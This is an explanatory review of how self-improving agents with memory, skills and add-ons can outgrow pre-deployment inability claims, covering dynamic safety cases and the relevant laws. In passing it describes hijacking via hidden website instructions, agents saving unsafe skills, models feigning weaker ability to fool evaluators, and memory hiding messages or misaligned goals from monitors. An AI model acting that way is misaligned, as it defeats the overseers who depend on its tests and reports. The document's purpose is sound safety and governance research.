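Half of each agent's learning tasks were malicious, far more than most deployed agents would see. All the agents ran on one model, MiniMax-M2.7. Mao and colleagues also tested several defences on OpenClaw, including their own, SafeEvolve. It checks each skill for unsafe steps when the agent writes it, and ranks risky skills lower when the agent searches the library. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repaired skill only if it still works on harmless tasks.

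| Defence | Harm in the new session | Harmless tasks completed in the new session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SecureClaw, an existing set of security rules | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

The three defences prevented harm about equally well, since SecureClaw and SafeEvolve differed by one run in 150. SecureClaw did so without reducing the agent's usefulness.

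Stored code can also become unsafe without changing. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models repeatedly rewrote programs that check permissions, to make them run more efficiently. Some new versions saved a permission and reused it, which was safe until the researchers changed the system so that permission could be withdrawn elsewhere. In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept an unsafe program because it still ranked programs by their old test scores, although its archive held a correct one each time. When the researchers rescored the archive with current tests, the system kept no program that failed them, though the programs it kept in 3 of the 48 runs failed on new combinations of events.

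*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, distinguishes evidence that a saved procedure is useful from evidence that an agent can safely reuse it in other situations. A procedure's past success is evidence only that it is useful. Most learning systems keep whatever succeeded, so they collect evidence of usefulness automatically but evidence of safety only if someone designs a check for it. The survey also found little evidence on whether an unsafe lesson, once removed, stays gone after an agent resumes learning.

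### Storing warnings as well as successes

Memory can hold safety lessons too. When Zhao and colleagues let GPT-4o save its refusals of harmful requests along with its other experience, its compliance with such requests rose much less than it did without them. It also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too readily.

More specific warnings may avoid this drawback. According to *MemEvoBench* (2026), agents underestimate a risk when their memories include only the times when taking it succeeded, such as gains from heavily leveraged investments. *SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that operate websites and desktop software. The system saves each skill with the steps that worked, lessons from failures, and risk guards, which are conditions that must hold before the agent uses the skill. For example, a guard may require the user's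 consent before the agent submits their data. The system derives guards from moments when the agent's planner noticed a possible breach of a written safety policy. If a guard's condition isn't met, the agent works out the step from scratch instead of using the saved code.

Chen and colleagues reviewed the skills three systems had learned. They found that 1 of SkillHarness's 46 skills broke the benchmark's safety policies, compared with 17 of 39 and 12 of 16 for two earlier systems. The researchers also tested agents on websites containing hidden instructions meant to hijack them. Attacks succeeded 20 per cent of the time against an agent without skills, 67.5 per cent against one that had learned skills only from successes, and 2.5 per cent against SkillHarness. SkillHarness completed 85 per cent of its tasks, compared with 56 per cent for the agent without skills.

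The guards probably contributed to this, but Chen and colleagues did not test them separately. In a second version of the test, removing the success conditions, failure lessons and guards together raised the attack success rate from 1.2 to 10.8 per cent. The guards cover only risks the agent met while learning, and the system stores no guards unless someone has written a safety policy.

A developer can instead check what the agent is about to do. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the retrieved memories before the agent answers. It caught at least 97 per cent of the violations caused by memories in the two invented offices, but around half of its alarms were false. Zhang, Shen and colleagues used a checker that blocks unsafe actions before they take effect. On all three of their benchmarks, Qwen3-30B with skills and the checker took fewer prohibited actions than it did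 without either, and completed slightly more harmless tasks. But on the household benchmark, it still took a prohibited action on 44 per cent of harmful requests.

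## When does a pre-deployment test stop describing the deployed system?

A pre-deployment test examines a system on one day, but an inability claim covers every day that people use it. To get from the test to the claim, a developer has to rely on six premises:

1. On the day of the test, the system was in state S(0) and scored below the danger threshold on the proxy tasks.
2. The testers brought out nearly everything the system could do in that state.
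3. The system keeps the weights that the testers examined.
4. Its harness gives it no tools or actions that the testers left out.
5. Nothing it stores helps it with the harmful task.
6. Each attempt at the harmful task starts as the test attempts did, with no knowledge of earlier failures.

If all six are true, the system stays below the threshold at every later time t. Each way of gaining ability after the test makes at least one of them false.

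| Route | Premise it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Saved notes | 5 (stored state) | A playbook from earlier tasks raised ACE's accuracy from 42.4 to 59.5 per cent |
| Self-made skills | 5 (stored state) | Within 30 minutes, Opus 5 solved 17.5 per cent of robot tasks without skills and 82.5 per cent with them |
| User add-ons | 4 (harness) and 5 (stored state) | A folder of instructions took agents from 0 to 44 successes in 54 attempts to detect network intrusions |
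| Weight updates | 3 (weights) | A small model went from solving none of eight selected puzzles to solving them in 72.5 per cent of attempts |
| Informed retries | 6 (fresh attempts) | Self-revising hacking agents scored 13.6 points higher than agents that made 16 fresh attempts |

A developer can give up some of these premises and keep the conclusion if the margin below the threshold is large enough. Let D be the danger threshold, s the score in the test, and C(t) the best score that anyone could get from the system in state S(t). The claim holds if, for every t,

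[C(0) − s] + [C(t) − C(0)] < D − s

The first bracket is the ability the system already had but the testers missed, and the second is the ability it has gained since testing. The margin in Goemans and colleagues' template has to cover both. In the invented network example, the threshold was 30 per cent, the cold-start score was 10 per cent and experience added 12 points. If the testers had also missed 8 points of ability on the first day, together they would have used up the whole 20-point margin.

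### Can a test show that an ability is missing?

Researchers disputed the elicitation premise before agents with memory were common. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued that tests can establish lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds. A system that fails a task may succeed later with more fine-tuning or better software around it, and testers have no principled way to tell when they have reached its limit.

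Barnett and Thiergart's main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5 per cent of the buffer overflows (flaws that let a program write past the end of its allotted memory) in one benchmark. With a new harness, it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. They also warned that a system partly competent at several parts of a dangerous task might pick up the missing parts from its context.

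OpenAI's safety policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds and disclose how they elicited them, so that others know what went untested.

But a developer worried about misuse only needs to know the most that certain people could get out of a model, not the most it could ever do. This is the reasoning in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Suppose 100 full-time contractors try to misuse a model and fail. They are probably more numerous and more skilled than the likely pool of lone terrorists, so the terrorists would probably fail too. Barnett and Thiergart agree that this could work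 in principle but think current tests fall well short of it.

The comparison assumes that the model and its surroundings stay fixed during deployment. Redwood Research's post proposes repeating the tests as conditions change, mostly to account for new techniques that outsiders publish, but an agent with memory changes even when no new techniques are published.

Testers can also quantify a negative result. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* treats the claim that a capability is absent as a statistical test against a chosen success rate. By the usual calculation for repeated failures, if an agent fails 59 trials in a row, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true success rate is below 5 per cent. After 299 failures in a row, they can be equally confident that it is below 1 per cent. This result applies to the state in which the agent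 began every trial. If the agent later saves a useful note, its success rate may change, and more trials from the old state will not detect the change.

The most formal version of the upper-bound problem concerns a model that hides what it can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes the model and its evaluator by the differences each can detect. A person who can tell ten shades of red apart can pretend to see only three, but someone who sees three can't pretend to see ten. Similarly, a model that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator can act like a weaker model, and an exact imitation can't be detected from its behaviour. Mahran concludes that a safety case based only on behaviour has to assume that the model cooperated.

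That proof assumes that the same input always gets the same reply, so it leaves out any learning from one test question to the next. A fully cooperative agent would satisfy Mahran's condition on the day of the test but could later learn to do things it couldn't do then. To claim that an agent with memory can't do something, evaluators have to assume both that it showed what it could do and that it won't learn much more.

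### Doesn't thorough elicitation already cover this?

The system tested in the laboratory may be more dangerous than anything it becomes after deployment, because good testers already give a model tools, remove its refusals and fine-tune it. OpenAI's policy calls for testing with the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and it mentions fine-tuning for models whose weights will be public. Weeks of training on hacking should teach a model more about hacking than the notes it saves while doing office work.

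For general skills, this is probably right. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues reply in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that such tests leave out information about the particular deployment. The most important example is knowledge of a target. Testers can't teach a model which of a hospital's servers will miss next spring's security update, or which employee approves payments without reading them, because they don't know which hospital will use the agent and some of these facts don't exist yet. An agent that maintains the hospital's network for six months will learn them as part of its job.

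Testers can partly allow for facts an agent may collect after deployment by inventing a target and putting the key facts about it in the agent's prompt. But if the agent then succeeds, the developer has to predict whether any deployed copy will collect similar facts, and a test of the model can't settle that.

The objection also depends on testers letting the agent learn from its failures, which they did not do in the hacking assessments that Wei and colleagues reviewed.

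### Small gains

Many of the measured gains from experience are small enough to fit within a margin of 10 or 20 points. For example, *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) tested an agent that converts databases from Oracle to PostgreSQL. The agent stored 311 memories over seven rounds. Its score for matching reference solutions rose from 0.141 to 0.155, and the estimated gain over its starting point was 0.012. One reason is that the memories included no verified successes until the last round, so the agent was learning only from counter-examples. The result is weak evidence about an agent that knows which of its attempts worked.

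A small gain in points can also matter if the starting score is low. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with fixed weights learned from feedback on 97 tasks. Mistral Large passed 6.4 per cent of its attempts without memory. Learning from its own experience added 3.9 points (95 per cent interval 0.8 to 7.2), and learning from instruction added 10.6. With a hypothetical danger threshold of 10 per cent, the agent would have scored below the threshold without memory and above it with either kind of learning.

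These averages also describe a typical agent, whereas an inability claim covers every agent. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that copies of one system will develop differently as they meet different users and tasks. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 separate memory stores, each with a one in 10,000 chance of collecting what a harmful task requires. If the stores are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, even though the average gain across all the stores could be close to zero.

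Measurements of gain also go out of date, as Epoch AI's board-game results did within three months.

### Local facts and general skill

An agent that has learned the quirks of an accounting program is no closer to designing a virus. The skill-library experiments support this point, since skills often helped with repeated tasks but helped much less with new ones. If dangerous tasks need broad expertise, an agent may never gain it from ordinary work.

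How reassuring this is depends on the task. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns the ability to replace scarce experts. Notes from office work are unlikely to add up to that, but notes from work closer to the subject might. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, an essay on regulation, the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) asks how useful an audit before release would be if a pharmaceutical company or university laboratory then used a model in ways that slowly added to its abilities. The case is hypothetical, and the essay is about models that keep learning through changes to their weights, which the leading general-purpose models are not known to do.

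Hacking is different because many frontier models already have much of the general skill, and a missing fact about one network may be what stops an attack. An agent can learn such facts by working on that network. The knowledge is useful against only one target, which limits the harm, but the agent is also likely to have passwords and permissions there. Someone who hijacked the agent or copied its notes would gain everything it had learned about the network.

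### Can't people just read the memory?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warned that learning in deployment makes tests go out of date, but it doesn't apply this warning to notes and retrieved documents. It considers a test of a model with fixed weights valid until the next version. That is reasonable for claims about the model alone. But a claim that an agent lacks an ability has to cover the whole system, so Pacchiardi and colleagues count saved notes and skills, as well as weight updates, as forms of continual learning.

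The kind of update makes a large difference. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, from Subramani and Arike's series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, rates updates by the degree to which they are readable and bounded. A limited folder of notes does well on both. A memory that stores a model's internal activity as numbers may be easy to delete but hard to read. Repeated weight updates with no limit on drift do badly on both.

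A developer can check readable notes, and can restore the tested system by removing a detachable memory. The essay expresses cautious optimism that today's behavioural tests will be good enough for agents whose updates are in text and sufficiently bounded, but much greater concern about opaque memories, especially those that many copies of an agent share.

This is the best of the four objections, but limiting the amount of text doesn't necessarily limit ability. A single folder of instructions changed the outcome of the network-intrusion task.

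Reading entries one at a time can also miss their combined effect. According to *Layered Mutability* (2026), the main danger in agents that modify themselves is drift from many small changes, which reviewing each edit separately doesn't catch. The invoice agent might note that payments under £5,000 need no second signature, that the finance director is away on Fridays, and that an old test account can still send money. Each note is useful for honest bookkeeping, but together they give most of the information needed to plan a theft.

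A developer who can't read all of a model's memory might ask the model to check it. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, which is about harmful goals spreading through shared memory, warns that an agent that endorses such a goal may not report it. An agent could also hide a message in ordinary-looking text. The post still recommends readable memory, but notes that developers may find it less competitive than other kinds.

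One disadvantage of storing what an agent has learned in text files is that anyone with access to them can copy it to another agent without having to steal a large and closely guarded set of weights.

### Why testers can't simply build the memory first

Testers could try to address these problems with a warm start, in which the agent begins the test with an existing history. This is practical for a short history, but many months of work are harder to imitate, partly because of the size of the memory.

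Redwood Research's post on shared memory argues that testers may be able to generate as many memory entries as a deployed agent would have, but those entries would lack the long causal history of real ones. For example, a note from January changes how the agent does a job in February, and the result of that job determines whether the note is kept. By June, the memory consists of whatever has lasted through hundreds of such steps. The post is about goals, but the same process should also select for notes that make an agent more capable. Real deployments also involve far more activity than any testing budget can cover, so a rare chain of events may happen in deployment but never in a test.

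Pacchiardi and colleagues add two possible obstacles, borrowed from the mathematics of systems that change over time. In the first, tiny differences between two histories grow until the agents behave quite differently, as small errors grow in a weather forecast. In the second, a system has several attractors, patterns of behaviour it tends to settle into. Which one it reaches depends on where it starts, so every simulated history might end in a harmless pattern while a rare sequence of inputs leads to a dangerous one. One example is enough to show that either problem exists, but to rule it out, testers would need to know something about every possible state of the system.

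They present both as plausible analogies and call for experiments to find out how common each is. The existing evidence is mixed. Changing the task order moved the *LifeMem* agents' scores by only about four points, but a single rewrite of the Dynamic Cheatsheet notes lowered scores by almost ten.

Testers need to test the agent in a state at least as capable as the worst one that deployment will produce, though that state doesn't have to reproduce any real history exactly. Expert-written skills and fine-tuning can probably give the agent enough general know-how, but testers can only guess at what it will learn about a particular place.

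### When one day of testing is enough

A test on one day can still support an inability claim if the following conditions hold:

- The weights and harness stay fixed, and either nothing carries over between sessions or the testers included the most helpful stored state that they could build.
- Users can't add tools or skills, or the testers gave the agent the best ones that specialists could make for the task.
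- The agent failed even with the decisive facts in its prompt, and the margin exceeds the combined allowance for missed ability and later gains.
- The testers let the agent learn from its failures and continued until its score stopped rising, or the target allows an attacker only one attempt.

Any of these is enough to make the result unreliable for later use:

- The developer updates the weights with data from use and doesn't repeat the dangerous-ability tests.
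- The harm depends on facts about a place or organisation where the agent works for a long time.
- The score was already close to the threshold, so that a few points of gain would cross it.
- The agent succeeded once testers supplied the missing facts, and nothing prevents it from collecting such facts itself.
- Many agents write to one shared store, or there are so many separate stores that a rare history becomes likely somewhere.
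- The system runs on users' own computers, where the developer can't see what they add or what the agent saves.

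## How can an inability claim cover a whole deployment period?

An agent that saves notes or accepts users' add-ons will seldom meet the conditions under which one day of testing is enough. Its developer can respond by changing the claim. Compare a snapshot claim with a period claim:

- Snapshot claim: the system, as tested, scores below the danger threshold.
- Period claim: for the next 60 days, under stated conditions, the system cannot reach any state that scores above the danger threshold.

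Testers can check the snapshot claim directly, because it concerns only S(0). What an agent learns in June can't change its test scores from April, so the claim never goes out of date, but it gives no assurance about what the agent can do in June. The period claim concerns every S(t) up to day 60, and most of those states don't exist yet when the developer makes the claim. To support it, the developer needs scores from copies of the system with aged memories, allowances for gains that the testers didn't measure, and a way to detect when the deployed system leaves the stated conditions.

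Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as covering a stated deployment window. Extending the window requires a reassessment, much like renewing a certificate in other regulated industries. They suggest two ways to show that a system will stay incapable throughout the window. The developer can keep testing it after release, which helps only if nobody steals the weights, because a developer can't withdraw a stolen model. Or the developer can forecast the system's abilities and show that they will stay comfortably below the dangerous level.

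Google DeepMind's published argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro was less explicit about time. The company argued that the model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme, or covertly pursue goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) and could not tell whether it covered only the language model or also its scaffolds, tools and long-term memory. They recommended that reviewers ask how long such a claim lasts and why, and that the developer state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. Developers are working to improve some of the abilities that the company said the model lacked, such as awareness of its situation, because they make products more useful.

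### Stating the conditions

Suppose a company sells an agent that looks after cloud servers for small businesses, and testers measure its hacking ability on a suite of practice exercises. To claim that the agent will lack a given hacking ability for the whole deployment period, the company has to fix six things, because a change in any of them could put the agent in conditions the testers didn't examine.

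| What the claim fixes | Condition in this example | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The tested version, with no training on live use | The company fine-tunes the model on customers' feedback |
| Harness | The tested release, with the same tools and permissions | An update adds a web browser |
| Add-ons | Only skills and connections on an approved list | A customer installs an unlisted network scanner |
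| Memory | A fixed maximum size, and no more than 60 days of work | The company doubles the size limit |
| Attempts | At most ten linked attempts at one task | The harness lets the agent retry all night |
| Who may write to the store | One customer's agent and staff | The company merges all its customers' notes |

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, drafted a claim for a fictional robot maker that wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write its product code. The claim is that the agent, including any updates to it, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. They define the agent by its model version, scaffold and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but not merge it until the new version passes the checks again. The company therefore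 keeps the claim current throughout the three months and doesn't have to assume that nothing will change.

Their case relies mainly on controls, and they expect to drop its inability argument in a later version. But their definition doesn't mention stored state, which would be a problem for an inability claim. An agent that learned a new procedure from its own notes would keep the same version number, scaffold and permissions, so nothing would prompt a re-test.

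### A worked example

The danger threshold for the cloud-server agent is 50 per cent of the exercises. The agent solves 20 per cent with an empty memory. In testing, copies that build up memories through realistic work solve 29 per cent after 30 days and 33 per cent after 60. The testers add 8 points for the best approved add-ons and 5 for measurement error.

| Age of memory | Measured score | With 8 points for add-ons | With 5 more for measurement error | Room below the threshold |
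|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 28% | 33% | 17 points |
| 30 days | 29% | 37% | 42% | 8 points |
| 60 days | 33% | 41% | 46% | 4 points |
| 90 days | Not tested | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The evidence supports the claim for only 60 days, though the agent won't necessarily become dangerous on day 61. If its score kept rising by 4 points a month, it would reach 37 per cent on day 90, and the allowances would bring the total to exactly 50 per cent. A company that wants to make a 90-day claim has to build 90-day memories and test them.

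The allowances need evidence too. Testers need about 240 independent attempts to be 95 per cent confident that the true score is no more than 5 points above a measured 33 per cent. The 8 points for add-ons may be too low if they come from tests on an agent with an empty memory, since agents sometimes gain more from users' skills and their own experience together than from either alone. Testers should therefore try the add-ons on the aged copies. The remaining 4 points are a very small allowance for any ability that the testers failed to bring out.

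The copies also represent only a few of the histories that customers will produce. Suppose the company has 10,000 customers, and its testers copy 299 of the customers' memories at random and find none that scores above the threshold. They can then be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the memories score above it, but almost 100 could still be dangerous. Random sampling can't realistically support a claim about every reachable state, so the testers have to try to build the worst history that the conditions allow.

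The claim would end before day 60 if scores rose or if the company changed the system in a way the tests didn't cover. For example, if the company merges all its customers' notes into one store on day 25, the claim lapses that day even if no score has risen, because the tests covered only separate stores. The company then has to test again.

Alternatively, suppose all the conditions hold and the company tests copies of some live memories every week. On day 40, an agent using one of these copies solves 39 per cent of the exercises. Adding the 13 points of allowances gives 52 per cent, which is above the threshold, so the claim ends. Any live score of 37 per cent or more would also end it. The company should start investigating at any score above 33 per cent, because that would mean customers' agents are learning more than the test copies did.

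### Dynamic safety cases

Someone has to notice these events and know which part of the argument they affect. A conventional safety case is a document that people can easily file away once the product is on sale. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), Denney and colleagues first proposed the dynamic safety case, which people revise throughout a system's life. They aimed to connect what monitors record in operation to specific changes in the argument.

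Cârlan and colleagues adapted this to frontier AI in 2024, using a hacking safety case as their example. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes their system as linking each claim to the current state of the AI system and partly automating the revisions. Its two main components are checkable safety arguments, which are claims that software can compare with the AI system's current state, and safety performance indicators, which are live measurements with limits attached.

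In the cloud-server example, the company could store the six conditions in a file that software compares with the live service every hour. If a customer installs an unlisted network scanner, the software marks the claim "add-ons contribute at most 8 points" as unsupported for that customer's agent, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. The company must have recorded in advance which claims depend on which. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends such a record for agents that modify themselves, so that each edit triggers checks of the assumptions it affects.

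The indicators come from UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, although aviation used similar measures earlier. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that each indicator compares a measured quantity with a limit and belongs to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim is false, and the developer has to find out why and respond, for example by correcting the safety case, changing the product or restricting its use. For a vehicle fleet, restrictions range from lower speeds to taking every vehicle off the road.

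A lagging indicator records harm that has already happened, such as a crash, while a leading indicator gives warning beforehand, such as a fail-safe activating unexpectedly. Under UL 4600, developers can't rely on lagging indicators alone. For the cloud-server agent, a confirmed break-in that used the agent would be a lagging indicator, and the weekly score of live memories, with its limit of 37 per cent, would be a leading one.

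A claim can also fail without any indicator crossing its limit. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose indicators that check the other indicators, for example by counting losses that came without warning. This problem is probably worse for inability claims than for safety claims about vehicles. A fleet with bad brakes produces near misses every day, but an agent that has become able to break into networks may show no sign of it until someone asks it to. Ordinary usage data won't reveal that ability, so the developer has to keep running proxy tasks on copies of the live system.

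After each update, the developer has to compare the agent with the fixed threshold as well as with the previous version. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* includes a template for systems that keep changing, in which the developer shows that each new version is not significantly worse than the previous one on safety tests. On its own, this comparison could mislead someone who relies on an inability claim. If each of 20 updates raises the cloud-server agent's score by 1.5 percentage points, no single update will look significant in a test with 240 attempts, but together they will take the agent from 20 per cent to the threshold of 50 per cent.

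*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a broader objection to safety cases that cover only a deployment window. Engineers judge an aircraft's safety by the decisions made throughout its design as well as by its tests, and its safety case covers it until it is retired. On this view, the company's evidence should include its test scores, its decision to keep customers' memories separate, and its reasons for that decision.

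### Drift bounds, logs and separate parts

The essay by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes several ways to keep test results meaningful for models whose weights change in use. According to the essay, none is fully developed, though researchers and companies have tried parts of some of them.

A drift bound limits how far the deployed model may move from the tested one, and crossing it triggers a re-test. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried something similar by training small models to keep their outputs close to the original's. Choosing what to measure is difficult. The internal refusal pattern they scored did not show which model was safer. The size of the stored state is also a poor guide, because one folder of instructions can be enough to change a result. For an inability claim, the most relevant measure of drift is the score on the proxy tasks, but it also takes the most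 resources to obtain.

Update logs are further along, at least for notes, and Anthropic's memory service already keeps one. If a live memory scored 39 per cent in the weekly test, the company could use the log to find out which entries changed the score. A log of training data is less useful when the weights change, because a developer can't tell from the data what the model learned.

The essay also suggests separating the parts of a system that hold its safe behaviour from the parts that learn. Robotics researchers have built versions of this, according to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026). In ENPIRE, people help build the safety and verification services, which the coding agents can use but can't modify. In RegenHarness, the component that writes updates can't weaken the rule for accepting them.

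*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a stricter design. The main model stays frozen, and the agent can change only a harness with numbered versions and a small adapter that steers the model. Each change must pass a statistical test, which issues a certificate that others can audit. The tests share an error budget, a fixed limit on the total chance of wrongly accepting changes. Without this limit, if 20 bad changes each had a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Sengupta ran each evaluation only once, so the results could partly reflect luck.

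Separation doesn't stop an agent from gaining abilities, because the part that learns can still gain them. A gate that accepts whatever makes the agent more useful would also accept a better way to break into servers, so the developer would need to test for dangerous abilities there too. Separation helps an inability claim mainly by keeping the tests and limits where the agent can't edit them.

### Validity horizons

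The essay's simplest proposal is that evaluators state how long their results remain valid. The evaluator METR did this in November 2025, after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged that, if progress stayed on trend, models OpenAI developed over the next six months were unlikely to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to survive independently of humans. This judgment covered a developer's future models rather than one agent's growing memory.

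METR mainly measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max this was about 2 hours 42 minutes. METR estimated a range of plausible growth rates from OpenAI's earlier models and used a value near the top of the resulting forecasts for April 2026, 13 hours 25 minutes. It judged that even a model with a 20-hour time horizon would not pose either danger. METR warned that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend, and that it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

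An expiry date alone is not enough, since an event can make a test result obsolete the next day. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) takes its model from DO-330, an aviation standard under which approval of a software tool lapses after certain changes unless the applicant shows that it still holds. The paper proposes that every AI safety document list the events that end its validity, a date on which it expires anyway, and the person responsible for starting the re-test. One suggested event is growth in the collection of documents that a system searches, a trigger that would suit an agent with a large memory.

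The claim's expiry date should also depend on how many jobs the agent does. Suppose the testers' 60-day memories each contain 600 jobs. A customer who gives the agent 40 jobs a day will reach that number in 15 days, so the claim should end after 60 days or 600 jobs, whichever comes first.

### How confidence falls with time

Even a careful inability claim carries some doubt before it is extended to a whole deployment period. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied a seven-part fragment of the hacking argument by Goemans and colleagues. Being 95 per cent confident in the whole fragment required about 99.3 per cent confidence in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95), which they thought would be very hard to achieve. A claim about a whole deployment period has more parts, because each condition has to hold every day.

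A simple model shows the effect. Let P₀ be the confidence on the day of the test, and q the chance in each month that a condition fails without anyone noticing. After t months, the confidence is

P(t) = P₀(1 − q)ᵗ

With P₀ at 95 per cent and q at 2 per cent, confidence falls to 91 per cent after two months and 75 per cent after a year. If better monitoring halves q, confidence is still 84 per cent after a year. Failures that the developer notices don't enter the formula, because they end the claim.

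The Oxford essay compares this loss to a half-life, but the decline may not be that smooth. The cloud-server agent gained 9 points in its first month and 4 in its second, so its margin shrank from 17 points to 4. The formula applies only up to day 60, because the developer has not tested an older memory. After that, the developer should treat the claim as unsupported, even if the formula still gives a high confidence.

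New evidence can also change the figure before then. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* describes work that uses Bayes' rule to update confidence from events in operation. Suppose the company is 95 per cent confident in its claim, and its monitors raise an alarm in 2 per cent of months if the claim is true and 30 per cent if it is false. One alarm would cut its confidence to about 56 per cent, while a month without alarms would raise it only to about 96 per cent. Passing a re-test that a safe system passes 95 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 5 per cent of the time would raise it from 95 to 99.7 per cent.

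## What do laws and company policies require when a system changes after testing?

A company that limits its inability claim to 60 days chose that limit itself. Whether anyone else can make it test again depends on the law and on the safety policies that large developers publish. These laws and policies were mostly written for products that a manufacturer updates, and they are a poor fit for an agent that changes through its own notes.

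### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has strict rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling one, the provider (the company that puts it on the market) must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider does this check itself.

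Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, a change to the system and its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider fixed it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

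Suppose a company sells an agent that ranks job applications and keeps notes on the candidates each customer's recruiters preferred. The company documents the maximum size of the notes, the accuracy it expects, and the largest gap it will accept between the selection rates for men and women. If the notes grow and all three stay within the documented limits, the company doesn't need a new assessment. If the notes push the gap past its limit, the change is outside what the company documented, and it probably has to assess the agent again. The company would also need a new assessment if it let the agent interview candidates, because that changes the agent's intended purpose.

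The article covers changes to "the system" and doesn't mention weights, so saved notes and skills could plausibly count as learning, though this interpretation isn't settled.

The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until, at the latest, 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The Act's current text will show which start dates apply.

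Article 43(4) would do little about the cloud-server agent in the previous section, whenever it starts to apply. The listed uses include safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but probably not routine upkeep of small businesses' servers. The assessment is also designed to check whether a product does its own job safely and fairly, not whether a customer could use it to break into someone else's network.

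### Medical devices that change after authorisation

Medical device regulators have the most developed practice for products that change. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before significantly changing an authorised device. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without applying again each time.

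The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for making them, with the data, the tests and the pass marks for each change
- an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks, separately and together

One example is Caption Guidance, software that helps nurses without specialist ultrasound training capture usable images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before the law existed, and its manufacturer, Caption Health, used a plan of this kind to cover future changes.

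Such a plan suits a product whose manufacturer decides when to change it and tests each change before release. An agent with memory changes as it works, differently for each customer, and its developer can't list in advance the notes it will save. The developer can set limits instead. A plan for the cloud-server agent could reuse the limits on memory and test scores from its 60-day claim.

A claim that an agent lacks an ability would also need a maximum score as its pass mark, whereas a device plan mostly sets minimum scores, because the new version must diagnose or guide at least as well as the old one.

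### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act addresses the risk of AI helping hackers or weapon makers mainly through a separate set of duties. Since August 2025, these have applied to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

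According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies with the new rules, the code requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. A signatory is therefore, in effect, always claiming that its model falls short of some tier, and that claim is useful only if it stays true while people use the model.

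OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, describes how the company meets the code. Before releasing a model, OpenAI records why it considers the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. After release, it looks for problems with automated classifiers, human review and investigations. It updates its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the original reasoning. The framework's examples are further training that materially changes the model's abilities, new uses or integrations into OpenAI's systems that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

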